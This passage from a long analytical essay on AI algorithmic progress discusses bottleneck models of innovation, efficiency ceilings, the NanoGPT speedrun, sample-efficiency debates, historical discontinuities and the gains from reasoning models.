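| 2 | C | A 0.5, B 0.4, C 0.7 | 1.4, 1.6 | Reject | 1.4 |
| 3 | B | A 0.3, B 0.1 | 0.8, 0.4 | Keep | 1.0 |
| 4 | A | A 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 | Keep | 0.8 |
| 5 | C | A 0.4, B 0.3, C 0.2 | 0.8, 0.9 | Reject | 0.8 |
| 6 | C | A 0.3, B 0.2, C 0.1 | 0.8, 0.6 | Keep | 0.6 |
| 7 | A | A 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 | Keep | 0.4 |

Attempt 3 succeeds even though it makes A more expensive. Attempt 5 fails even though it would have cut the cost of C by two-thirds, because the new versions of A and B would have cost too much. By then C accounts for three-quarters of the total cost. Once an attempt on C succeeds and the cost of A comes back down, the total cost has halved.

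The next success for C will be much harder to find. The chance that three random costs add up to less than s is s³/6 when s is at most 1, so an attempt on C has about a 9% chance of success when s is 0.8 and about a 1% chance when s is 0.4. An attempt on A still has a 10% chance.

A component can improve through any cluster that contains it, and in the long run it improves mostly through the smallest one. The smallest clusters containing A, B and C have one, two and three components respectively. The design complexity, d*, is the largest of these numbers, here 3, and it replaces d in the formula above. The component with the largest number improves most slowly and eventually makes up most of the cost, so it sets the rate at which the whole improves.

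### Steady progress or long pauses

The number of components tied for slowest determines how steady the improvement is. In the example, C alone is slowest. After many attempts, A and B will cost very little and C will make up nearly the whole total. When an attempt on C succeeds, the three components each cost, on average, a quarter of the old total. A and B soon become cheap again through their own smaller clusters, so the total settles at roughly a quarter of its old level. The chance of another success on C is then lower by a factor of 4³, or 64, so the next wait is about 64 times as long as the previous one.

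Averaged over many possible histories, the cost still falls along a smooth curve. In any single history, it stays flat for long stretches and occasionally drops by a large amount. Two technologies with the same design could also have very different histories by chance.

If many components tie for slowest, they tend to improve at different times. If ten of them each account for a tenth of the total cost, a 75% cut in one lowers the total by only 7.5%, so the total follows the average curve closely.

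McNerney and colleagues ran 50,000 simulated histories for each of three designs with seven components. In the first, four components tied for slowest and progress was steady. In the second, one component was much slower than the rest, and costs stayed flat for long periods before dropping sharply. After a big improvement in that component, the total cost fell faster than usual until the component dominated it again. In the third, two components dominated, and progress was steadier than in the second design but less steady than in the first. The second and third designs had the same long-run rate of progress.

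Efficiency can therefore grow steadily even if slow components limit it. A smooth trend could mean that many components are equally slow.

### What researchers have tested

Testing the model is difficult even for ordinary technologies. Researchers can't count attempts at innovation directly, so they use substitutes such as cumulative production, research spending or time. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that γ is hard to measure separately. The design complexity also depends on how finely engineers divide the technology into components, so a chart of a car's main systems will give a different result from a chart of its individual parts.

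MIT News reported in 2011 that tests of the model on large datasets were still to come. Jessika Trancik, who helped develop the model, told MIT News that it was most useful at that point for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as types of solar cell.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions*, describe their study as the first empirical test of whether links between components slow improvement. They counted how often six keywords that signal such links appeared in patents from 27 fields of technology. Fields with fewer of these keywords tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the keyword count was 0.56 (p = 0.002).

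This supports the general idea, but a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation between fields. Keyword counts are also an indirect measure of how components interact. The formula of McNerney and colleagues predicts improvement per attempt, but a yearly rate also depends on the number of attempts per year, so a field that attracts many new researchers could improve quickly despite a complicated design.

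Nobody appears to have applied the model to AI by mapping the links between components of a training recipe and comparing the resulting design complexity with the speed of progress. Researchers could map the links by swapping each component in turn and recording which others they had to retune. Counting attempts would be harder, because AI companies rarely publish failed experiments.

The existing evidence on AI does not show that a few slow components limit the overall rate of algorithmic progress, but it does support two narrower claims. The AlphaEvolve result shows that a large gain in one part can be a small gain overall. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues show that components of a transformer depend on each other, at least in small models.

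Some of the model's assumptions also fit AI poorly. The compute used per token is a sum over a network's parts, but the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss is not. The model keeps the links between components fixed, whereas the move from LSTMs to transformers replaced most of the design. It also treats innovation as random search, though McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who knows the science and remembers past attempts should do better. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) similarly criticizes this model and its predecessors for leaving out the exchange between science and technology.

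### Whether researchers can work around slow parts

One objection to this argument is that researchers can move people and money to whichever part falls behind. Suppose the slow half of the 100-hour job consists of waiting for experiments. Making the other half 10 times faster saves engineers 45 hours. If they use that time to make experiments run twice as fast, future jobs of this kind take 30 hours, which is 3.3 times faster than the original and well past the limit of 2.

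Researchers could also replace some of the slow work with fast work. Suppose that doing twice as much analysis, which is now fast, would let them learn the same amount from half as many experiments. The analysis would then take 10 hours and the experiments 25, making the whole job 2.9 times faster. Amdahl's law is still correct, but it assumes that each result requires a fixed amount of slow work, and researchers may be able to reduce that amount.

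If every part can be improved, improving them one at a time can also produce steady progress. Suppose a training run consists of 20 kernels that each take 5% of the time. Speeding up one of them by 23% shortens the run by only about 1%, but doing the same for all 20 makes the whole run 23% faster. A series of such projects would look much like the steady small gains that Amodei describes.

However, choosing the right target has a limited effect in the model of linked components. In the example with A, B and C, researchers who choose at random make one attempt in three on C. If they concentrated almost entirely on C, they could make nearly three times as many attempts on it. Since the cost falls with the cube root of the number of attempts, this would lower the cost by a factor of at most 1.44. With 100 components, one bottleneck and the same design complexity, the factor could be as high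 as 4.6. Researchers would get this valuable gain only once, and halving the cost again would still take 8 times as many attempts.

A lasting improvement requires better guesses or a different design. If researchers could build on the current version so that every attempt had the same chance of cutting the cost by a given percentage, the cost would fall exponentially with the number of attempts. They could also redesign the technology to remove links between components. If changing C no longer affected A, the design complexity in the example would fall from 3 to 2, and halving the cost would take 4 times as many attempts instead of 8 times as many. Koen Frenken, an economist of innovation quoted by MIT News, concluded that companies should spend research money on simplifying existing technologies as well as on inventing new ones.

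Redirecting effort to a slow component doesn't help if the component needs something that researchers can't supply by working harder. An engineer who finishes writing code early can't turn the spare hours into more chips, and a long training run has to finish before anyone knows its final result. How much an automated coder would speed up AI research depends largely on how well labour can replace compute, which is a separate empirical question.

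Efforts to remove a bottleneck can also fail because nobody can tell which part is slow. Suppose a training cluster could load only 20,000 tokens a second and its network could handle only 20,000. Improving either one alone would not make the cluster faster. Engineers who tested one change at a time and kept only those that helped would reject both improvements, although together they would make the cluster several times faster. Testing changes in pairs would solve this, but 100 possible changes make 4,950 pairs, and each test uses compute.

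Even if a team identifies the slowest part and has the resources to work on it, that part may already be close to a physical or mathematical limit. Further effort then brings almost no gain, and the team can make progress only by finding a design that doesn't need the part.

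## The view that efficiency gains run into ceilings

Some improvements have a fixed maximum. If a training run already uses half of its chips' maximum computing speed, better software can at most double the run's speed. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes argues that much of the engineering behind cheaper training has this kind of limit, so the savings from it can't keep multiplying year after year.

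He sorts progress in language models into five categories:

| Category | Examples | Byrnes's estimate of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning methods | Network designs, optimizers | Less than 10-fold since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correction to model size and data |
| Longer context | Forms of attention that need less memory | Important, but he has no figure |
| Optimisations | Shorter number formats, better division of work between chips, FlashAttention | Perhaps 20-fold over a hasty first version |
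| Data | Expert-written examples, distillation | Large, but he has no general figure |
| Changes that efficiency can't express | Reasoning, tools, images and sound | None |

The ceiling argument concerns optimisations, which mostly get the same calculation done faster and don't help the model learn more from each token. Byrnes thinks they can still yield about a 3-fold gain many months into a project, after engineers have made the easy improvements. He does not believe they can yield gains of 10-fold in two years, 100-fold in four and 1,000-fold in six.

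Byrnes's interest comes from an older debate about how close researchers usually are to the best possible version of what they are doing. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, guessed in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could nearly match the machine learning of 2017 within three years, if they had 2017's hardware, data and software tools. The opposite view is that there are always many improvements left, which add up to orders of magnitude but take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes leans towards Christiano's side, except for entirely new approaches, and thinks the history of language models weakly supports it.

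### Limits on chips and number formats

Utilisation can't exceed 100%, so a run that achieves 40% of its chips' peak speed can gain at most a factor of 2.5. At the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated for pretraining, that equals less than 11 months of progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a kernel running at 50% efficiency can at most double its efficiency.

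The speedup from using shorter numbers is limited too. Chips can multiply short numbers faster than long ones, so developers have moved to formats with fewer bits. On a chip built for it, halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the peak speed. Going from 16 bits to one bit takes four halvings, so the speedup would be at most a factor of 16, and rounding errors may well make training impractical long before that. Much of this gain also depends on buying new chips. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that a GPU (the type of chip most developers use) from 2018 is of little use for running a model in 8-bit numbers.

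A 16-bit run at 40% utilisation that somehow reached both limits would become 40 times faster, which equals about three and a half years of progress at the same 8-month rate.

### Why utilisation stays flat

These are the utilisation figures, mentioned earlier, that a commenter on the essay gathered:

| System or model | Year | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | 2019 | 1 V100 | 30% |
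| PaLM | 2022 | about 6,000 TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 12,000 GPUs | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 32,000 H100 | 39% |

The commenter wrote the list largely with an AI model, so the individual figures are less reliable than the developers' own reports. The figures are also not fully comparable. The 2019 figure is for a single chip, so it includes no time lost waiting for data from other chips. The Llama 4 figure is a share of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic. An H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit arithmetic, so if the run mostly used that, it achieved only about 20% of the chips' peak.

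Engineers may have made progress even if utilisation stayed flat, because using more chips or faster ones can lower it. Suppose a training step takes 8 seconds of arithmetic, after which the chips spend 2 seconds exchanging results, so they do arithmetic 80% of the time. If the developer uses four times as many chips for the same step, the arithmetic takes only 2 seconds, but the exchange still takes about 2, so the share falls to 50%. Chips that calculate four times as fast would have the same effect if the network stayed the same.

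Engineers can recover the loss, for example by letting the chips exchange one set of results while they calculate the next. If this brings utilisation back to 80%, each step takes 2.5 seconds instead of 4, which makes training 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. But utilisation is only back where it started. Byrnes compares this to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

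New chips cause similar losses. A commenter on the essay writes that each generation of GPUs tends to reach a lower share of its peak performance, and that modern GPUs get about 60% on a pure matrix multiplication, while Google's TPUs get about 95%. Optimisation work therefore never ends, but most of its value comes from making larger clusters and faster chips usable. This is why Byrnes suspects double counting in Amodei's estimate.

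### The NanoGPT speedrun

The public contest *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) shows how far repeated optimisation can go when the hardware and the target stay the same. Contributors compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on a collection of web text as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. They may change almost anything about the model and its training, but not the stream of training text. They must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target.

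The starting point was a 45-minute run from May 2024 that reproduced the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. By late January 2025 the record was 2.93 minutes, a 15-fold improvement in eight months. These were the largest steps in that period:

| Date | Change | Minutes before and after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Several changes to the network's design | 22.3, 15.2 | 1.47 |
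| June 2024 | Better learning rate and rotary encoding | 45, 31.4 | 1.43 |
| November 2024 | FlexAttention, a library for faster attention | 7.2, 5.03 | 1.43 |
| November 2024 | Extra connections between layers, and smaller changes | 10.8, 8.2 | 1.32 |
| October 2024 | The Muon optimizer | 31.4, 24.9 | 1.26 |

Progress then slowed sharply. Wang (2026) reported a record of 77.34 seconds in June 2026, only 2.3 times as fast as the early 2025 record under the timing rules introduced that February. Training time had halved about every two months at first, but the next halving took about 13 months. The first 20 improvements each made training about 15% faster on average, while the next 56, up to March 2026, averaged about 1.3%.

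METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, classified all 77 records up to that point by how original each change was and where the idea came from (METR, 2026). The total speed-up was 31-fold. Techniques that contributors took directly from a paper or software library account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of existing work for 3.0, and inventions for 1.6. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. This suggests that contributors began by catching up with published research and slowed down when they had used most of it. METR's analyst classified the records with the help of an AI coding tool, and another analyst might have classified them differently.

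The slowdown is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it appears. The record stayed close to 3 minutes for the first half of 2025, and some observers concluded that it had reached its limit, but from July it fell by another 20% in three months. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes from that period, each worth between half a second and 4 seconds. Most were made by the post's author, who does not work in AI and had been studying language models in spare time for about six months. If a newcomer could find so many improvements, the plateau was probably due more to a lack of attention than to a lack of possible gains. METR also reports that an AI system called Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a problem human contributors had missed for months.

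The speedrun also shows why a limit on optimisation need not limit training efficiency as a whole. According to Jordan, the original run needed 10 billion tokens and the 3-minute version needed 0.73 billion, nearly 14 times fewer. Training time fell 15-fold, so the chips were processing text only about 10% faster, and almost all of the net gain came from learning more per token. Engineering helped, but later models had extra parts that took time to compute, which probably cancelled much of the benefit.

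A rough calculation supports this. By the approximation C ≈ 6ND, the original run took about 7.4 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 can do at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the eight chips ran at around 35% of their peak. Using the chips better, in the same number format, could have made this run at most about 3 times faster. Contributors achieved a 15-fold gain only because they also improved how the model learns.

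How much of this carries over to large models is less clear. Jordan trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using the methods of October 2024. Matching the full GPT-2 on HellaSwag cost $233, compared with $576 for an earlier reproduction, a 2.5-fold reduction. The same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times faster. Jordan expects some of the tricks to fail at larger sizes, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. But Muon, which improved learning per token by a factor of about 1.5 in the contest, has since been used to train large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

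### Nanochat and the fall in the cost of GPT-2

Nanochat, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, has a target that entrants can also reach by using better data. Nanochat's *Leaderboard* ranks entries by how long they take, on one machine with eight H100s, to outperform the full GPT-2 on a combined score from 22 tests. In an announcement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Karpathy reported a time of 3.04 hours, compared with a week on 32 TPUs for OpenAI's original run in 2019. This result is behind the 600-fold fall in cost that Byrnes tried to break down.

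Many of the latest improvements came from the NanoGPT speedrun, which is further evidence that some of its methods work on larger models. Byrnes guesses that optimisations contributed a factor of 2.5, which is only about a fifth of the non-hardware gain on a logarithmic scale. By that estimate, most of the trend would continue even if optimisations stopped completely.

Other estimates give engineering a larger role. METR cites an analysis by Parker Whitfill that puts the total speed-up in GPT-2 training since 2019 at 707-fold on fixed hardware. Whitfill estimates that the FLOP needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. That leaves a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for doing the arithmetic faster, for example with lower-precision numbers and FlashAttention. This is close to the 20-fold gain that Byrnes thinks possible over a hasty first version. METR also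 cites a much lower estimate by Hans Gundlach, who puts the total reduction in cost at about 75-fold.

These totals depend heavily on the starting point. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPUs, which may already have run at high utilisation, so one commenter on Byrnes's essay doubted that optimisation could have saved even a factor of 10. But if Whitfill's figure is right, it supports the case for a ceiling. A run that now uses 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation could repeat a 20-fold gain only once, by raising utilisation to 100% and switching to one-bit numbers.

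### How far better learning could go

Learning methods have no obvious limit comparable to 100% utilisation, so some researchers use human learning as a guide to what is possible. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (June 2026) notes that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many. In the strategy game StarCraft II, a person can become competitive in well under a year, while DeepMind's AlphaStar learned from about 18 years' worth of human games and then 13,300 years of playing against itself.

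In June 2026 Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that it is unclear whether models have become much better at learning from a given amount of data in recent years. He thinks they have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and that making models larger can't by itself close the gap with humans.

His argument uses the loss formula with separate terms for parameters and data, loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. When a developer balances model size and data optimally, the parameter term is β/α times as large as the data term. An infinitely large model would have a parameter term of zero. The data term could then be 1 + β/α times as large as before without raising the total loss, so the model would need less data by a factor of

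(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the exponents Hoffmann and colleagues published (α = 0.34 and β = 0.28), this comes to about 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. A gap of 100,000 would shrink only to about 10,000, which he takes as a sign that humans are on a different scaling curve.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* replies that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours already has nearly two decades of experience of the physical world and a brain shaped by evolution. A randomly initialised network has to learn all of this from its training data. In support, one of the post's readers cites a program with built-in assumptions about objects, physics and goals that learned simple video games almost as efficiently as people.

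In a comment on the post, Byrnes accepts that driving is an awkward comparison but still believes the brain has a much better learning method. He argues that if general experience were the whole explanation, developers could get a competent driver by giving an existing algorithm 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. No current algorithm can do that. He also doubts that the amount of sensory data explains much, because people who are blind or deafblind from birth are about as intelligent as anyone else.

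For training efficiency, the difference between needing less data and needing less compute matters more than who is right about the brain. The post argues that most of the plausible ways to close the gap would take more compute than current training does. A system that simulates thousands of games before each real one may need few real games, but it has to compute all the simulated ones. Byrnes nevertheless guesses that a human-level system could eventually learn everything on "one consumer gaming GPU", mainly because of how much computation he thinks the brain does. The human example is therefore good evidence that better learning from limited data is possible, but it doesn't provide an agreed estimate of how much further training compute could fall.

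### When one curve flattens and another begins

Even if every method has a ceiling, efficiency can keep rising as long as researchers find new methods in time. Cunningham and colleagues note that some algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may keep improving, unlike a kernel that is already at 50% of its limit. Byrnes allows for this by making an exception for new approaches. One reader of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives the example of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which went from a new technique to a central part of training for every leading model within 2025.

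A long trend made of such curves requires a steady supply of new methods. If each method eventually multiplies efficiency by F and a new one arrives every T years, efficiency grows by a factor of F^(1/T) a year. If each method yields a tenfold gain, growth of 2.7-fold a year, the 2024 estimate for pretraining, requires a new method about every 2.3 years. Growth of tenfold a year, Anson Ho's best guess, requires one every year. If the interval between methods doubles each time, growth slows even though each method yields the same gain.

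The gains must also multiply instead of overlapping, and the slow parts of the process must not absorb them.

AI systems may be better at improving existing methods than at inventing new ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a trained model run faster, than with new network designs, which take expensive experiments to evaluate. If gains from the easily checked work also have a low ceiling, the result could be what they call a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that ends when those gains reach their limit.

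Early results from the speedrun fit this expectation but don't confirm it. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran about 10,000 automated experiments on a version of the contest. Its agents were very good at searching for settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. METR found no deep ideas among the four official records that credit an AI agent. But it also noted that recent human records look much the same and that four cases are too few for a comparison.

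New methods are also harder to work with at first because they have no textbooks, blog posts or existing code, a disadvantage Forethought calls the "paradigm tax". It expects this to matter particularly for AI systems that do research, because their skill will at first depend on the vast amount people have written about transformers.

Each new method also needs its own round of engineering, and part of that work only recovers time that the method itself added. Muon made the speedrun 1.26 times as fast when Jordan and a collaborator introduced it. Refinements within a week sped up the run by another factor of 1.12, and spreading Muon's extra calculations across the eight chips sped it up by a further factor of 1.16. That last step counts as a record, but it mostly recovered time that Muon had added.

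## Whether gains arrive evenly or in jumps

If each method eventually levels off and another replaces it, the overall trend depends on how often large improvements arrive and how big they are. A forecaster who expects many small gains can extend last year's rate with some confidence, but one who expects a few large gains should allow for years with almost no progress and others with far more than usual.

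### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed past technologies in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would predict, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. If a new invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in 5 years, a discontinuity of 95 years. AI Impacts calls discontinuities of 10 to 100 years moderate and longer ones large. It calls a discontinuity robust if the old trend was clear enough that the new result plainly departs from it, which is a matter of judgement.

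Efficiency in AI grows by a factor each year, so the calculation uses logarithms. If the trend is a factor of g a year, a sudden gain of G is worth ln G / ln g years of progress:

| Sudden gain | Trend of 1.7 a year (image classifiers to 2019) | Trend of 2.7 a year (language models to 2023) | Trend of 10 a year (Anson Ho's 2026 guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1 year |
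| 100-fold | 8.7 years | 4.6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000-fold | 13 years | 7 years | 3 years |

A given gain counts as a smaller jump in a field that is already improving quickly. If the compute needed falls 2.7-fold each year, a single improvement would have to cut it about 20,000-fold to count as even a moderate discontinuity. Even the 352-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to transformers would equal only about six years of progress at that rate, and developers got it gradually as their budgets grew. AI progress could therefore depend heavily on a few big ideas and still have no discontinuities by this standard.

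### Christiano and Yudkowsky

In 2021, Paul Christiano argued at length about whether AI progress would come in jumps with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. Both cared mainly about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano had predicted that the world economy would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow more or less as usual until an AI became capable enough to bypass it.

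In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that new inventions usually start out too weak to matter much. By the time they are good enough to matter, many people are working on them, and progress becomes the sum of many small improvements. Big jumps, he said, are most common in areas that few people have worked on. He thought deep learning already looked like a typical industry in 2021, with fewer surprises each year and new ideas that increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size would. He expected AI to develop like semiconductors, aeroplanes or solar panels, and asked Yudkowsky for examples, other than nuclear weapons, of technologies that had the kind of sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind.

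Yudkowsky had set out his case a few days earlier, in an exchange with Christiano. He accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that the precursors must have been nearly as useful. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost able to do so. In AI, he pointed to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which added little to existing techniques but still broke the trend in playing strength. He also argued that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery that humans have but far less than a proportionate share of human achievements. In his view, people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one, and world output is a poor guide to any single invention because it is smooth only as a result of adding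 together so many things.

The two men tried to settle the case of Go with numbers. Christiano cited Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, which found that programs had improved by about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year from 1980. He then switched to Elo, a rating system based on results between players. By DeepMind's figures, AlphaZero was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took 5, so AlphaZero was 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for the extra hardware the program used during play, and something more because programs that play against themselves tend to get inflated ratings. His final guess was 10 years, twice his first guess, and he admitted that this was "just a lot bigger than 5".

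That is just large enough to count as a moderate discontinuity, so it supports Yudkowsky's claim that AI progress can jump. But it also fits Christiano's explanation of when jumps happen, because few people had worked seriously on computer Go before DeepMind assigned a large engineering team to it. Language models now attract far more money and attention than computer Go did, so if Christiano is right, their progress should be smoother.

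Much of the dispute concerns the step from better technology to useful results. Yudkowsky's best examples involve a threshold, such as whether an aeroplane can fly. A language model's loss has no such threshold, and a method that almost works usually reaches a loss nearly as good as one that fully works. His argument is therefore stronger for particular abilities, such as completing a long task without a fatal mistake, than for the compute needed to reach a given loss. A single idea could still greatly reduce that compute, as the transformer did.

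Christiano also predicted that, on most tasks, the compute needed for a fixed result would fall by less than a factor of 2 a year. Most later estimates for language models are higher, so he probably underestimated the speed of progress. This doesn't mean that gains came in jumps, since fast progress can also be smooth.

### Why uneven steps can look smooth

One tenfold gain is worth 12.6 gains of 1.2, because multiplying by 1.2 that many times gives 10. Dario Amodei's compute multipliers include both kinds, and whether his guess of fourfold growth a year describes steady progress depends on how often the tenfold gains arrive. The table leaves out his medium-sized gains of 2 and assumes that growth is exactly fourfold:

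| One tenfold gain every | Share of progress from tenfold gains, on a logarithmic scale | Gains of 1.2 needed each year for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 83% | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 55% | 3.4 |
| 5 years | 33% | 5.1 |
| 10 years | 17% | 6.3 |

All four rows have the same long-run growth rate. In the first row, next year's progress depends mostly on whether a big idea arrives. In the last, the small gains alone would multiply efficiency by about 3.2 each year, so progress would be slower but still substantial during a decade without a big idea.

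Averaging over many projects makes jumps even harder to see. If 100 independent projects each had a one in ten chance of a tenfold gain in any year and no other source of progress, a single project would show no progress in most years and a tenfold jump about once a decade. In about three years out of four, between 7 and 13 of the projects would jump, and the geometric average across all 100 would rise by a factor of between 1.17 and 1.35. On a chart, that would look like steady growth of about 26% a year.

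Averaging works less well if the projects are not independent. AI companies read the same papers and copy what works, so a big idea can reach all of them within months and appear as a jump in the average too. But a company may need several attempts to get a new method working well, which spreads the gain over time. A big idea can also produce a smooth trend if its benefit grows with training compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, a single slow component can produce long pauses and sudden drops in cost without any unusually good idea. The shape of a trend is therefore weak evidence about how many ideas produced it.

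### Evidence from other technologies

AI Impacts looked for discontinuities in 38 trends from 21 areas, ranging from bridge spans to chess programs. It found 63 events that put some trend at least ten years ahead. Ten of these produced large, robust discontinuities. The other 53 were smaller or less certain: five were moderate but robust, and 48 departed from trends too unclear for the departure to mean much. These are some of the ten, with AI Impacts' estimates of their size:

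| Event | What improved | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military payload | 351 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
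| YBa2Cu3O7, a ceramic, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 |

On average, the large, robust discontinuities accounted for 16% of a trend's progress on a logarithmic scale. This favours Christiano, particularly since AI Impacts chose trends that it thought likely to contain jumps. It describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. But only 12 of the 38 trends had such a discontinuity, and in those 12, these discontinuities accounted for 38% of total progress. The remaining progress includes the moderate and uncertain jumps, so it did not all come from small steps.

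The selection problem can also lead to undercounting, since AI Impacts studied some trends over fairly short periods and could have missed jumps outside them. The size of a jump also depends on how the earlier trend is extrapolated. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous 19th-century steamship, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially. If growth had already been accelerating towards a limit in the 1860s, as the data on British warships suggest, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

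Many of the largest figures also reflect very slow earlier progress. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) notes that the tallest structures took about 7,000 years to grow from 5 to 13 metres before Egypt's first great pyramid reached 62.5 metres. That fivefold increase equalled more than 1,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A fivefold gain in the efficiency of language models would equal less than two years of progress at the rate in the 2024 estimate.

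Some of the cases show that smooth progress in one quantity can produce a jump in another. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough. By then they were about four times as fast as the best ships. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had had the range to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure. The first telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. A benchmark that requires a model to complete a whole task could show a similar jump even if every skill the task needs had improved gradually.

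With the superconductor, by contrast, the rate of progress changed. The record temperature had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and rose by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace thinks new technologies may often bring faster progress instead of a single jump. In such cases, the years of progress gained on the first day are a poor guide to the invention's eventual importance.

Evidence from algorithms is more directly relevant. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' progress in the strength of chess programs between 1984 and 2018. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reports a smaller jump in 2007, of a little over five years. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI about as capable as a person across most kinds of thinking.) AlexNet did not advance image recognition by more than ten years either, although AI Impacts had only two years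 of earlier competition results to define the trend.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021), the textbook survey mentioned earlier, found that only about half of all algorithm families improved much. This suggests that the field as a whole can improve quickly even if many problems see almost no progress, but it doesn't show whether the successful families improved in many steps or a few.

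The size of the jump from a better algorithm also depends on the size of the problem. A simple way to sort a list of n items takes about n² steps, while a better one takes about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and about 50,000 times faster for a million. If people sorted only thousand-item lists when it was invented, they would have recorded a 100-fold jump, and the rest of the gain would have arrived gradually as lists got longer.

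Yudkowsky's side could reply that general intelligence may depend on one simple algorithm, and that finding it would bring a huge gain. AI Impacts finds this argument weak, because people have invented many simple things and jumps are still rare. It would take the argument more seriously if simple inventions caused jumps more often than other inventions do. This reasoning seems right as a starting point, though the rarity of jumps doesn't rule out an exception.

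### The gain from reasoning models

Reasoning models are the best recent test of whether one idea can produce a jump in language models. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. A year later, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated reasoning models' compute-equivalent gain over GPT-4o, their likely predecessor. They used a curve fitted to the training compute and benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models.

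The gain for o1 was about 9 on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond. Across this benchmark, two mathematics benchmarks and a similar comparison between two Claude models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Ho and Berg think the reasoning models probably needed less than 20% more training compute than the models they were based on. The gain is at least as large as many estimates for the transformer at the time of its invention.

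However, a reasoning model also uses much more compute each time it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can work with or without extended reasoning, which allowed Ho and Berg to separate the effect of training from that of longer reasoning. The two contributed about equally, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributed a factor of about 3. The separation is incomplete, because even without extended reasoning the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor. Extended reasoning increased its output by another factor of 10 to 20. Ho and Berg also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

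Another problem probably makes the estimate too low. The GPT models used for the curve improved partly because pretraining methods got better over time, so the curve overstates the effect of compute. Correcting for this would raise the estimate of how much compute an ordinary model needs to catch up.

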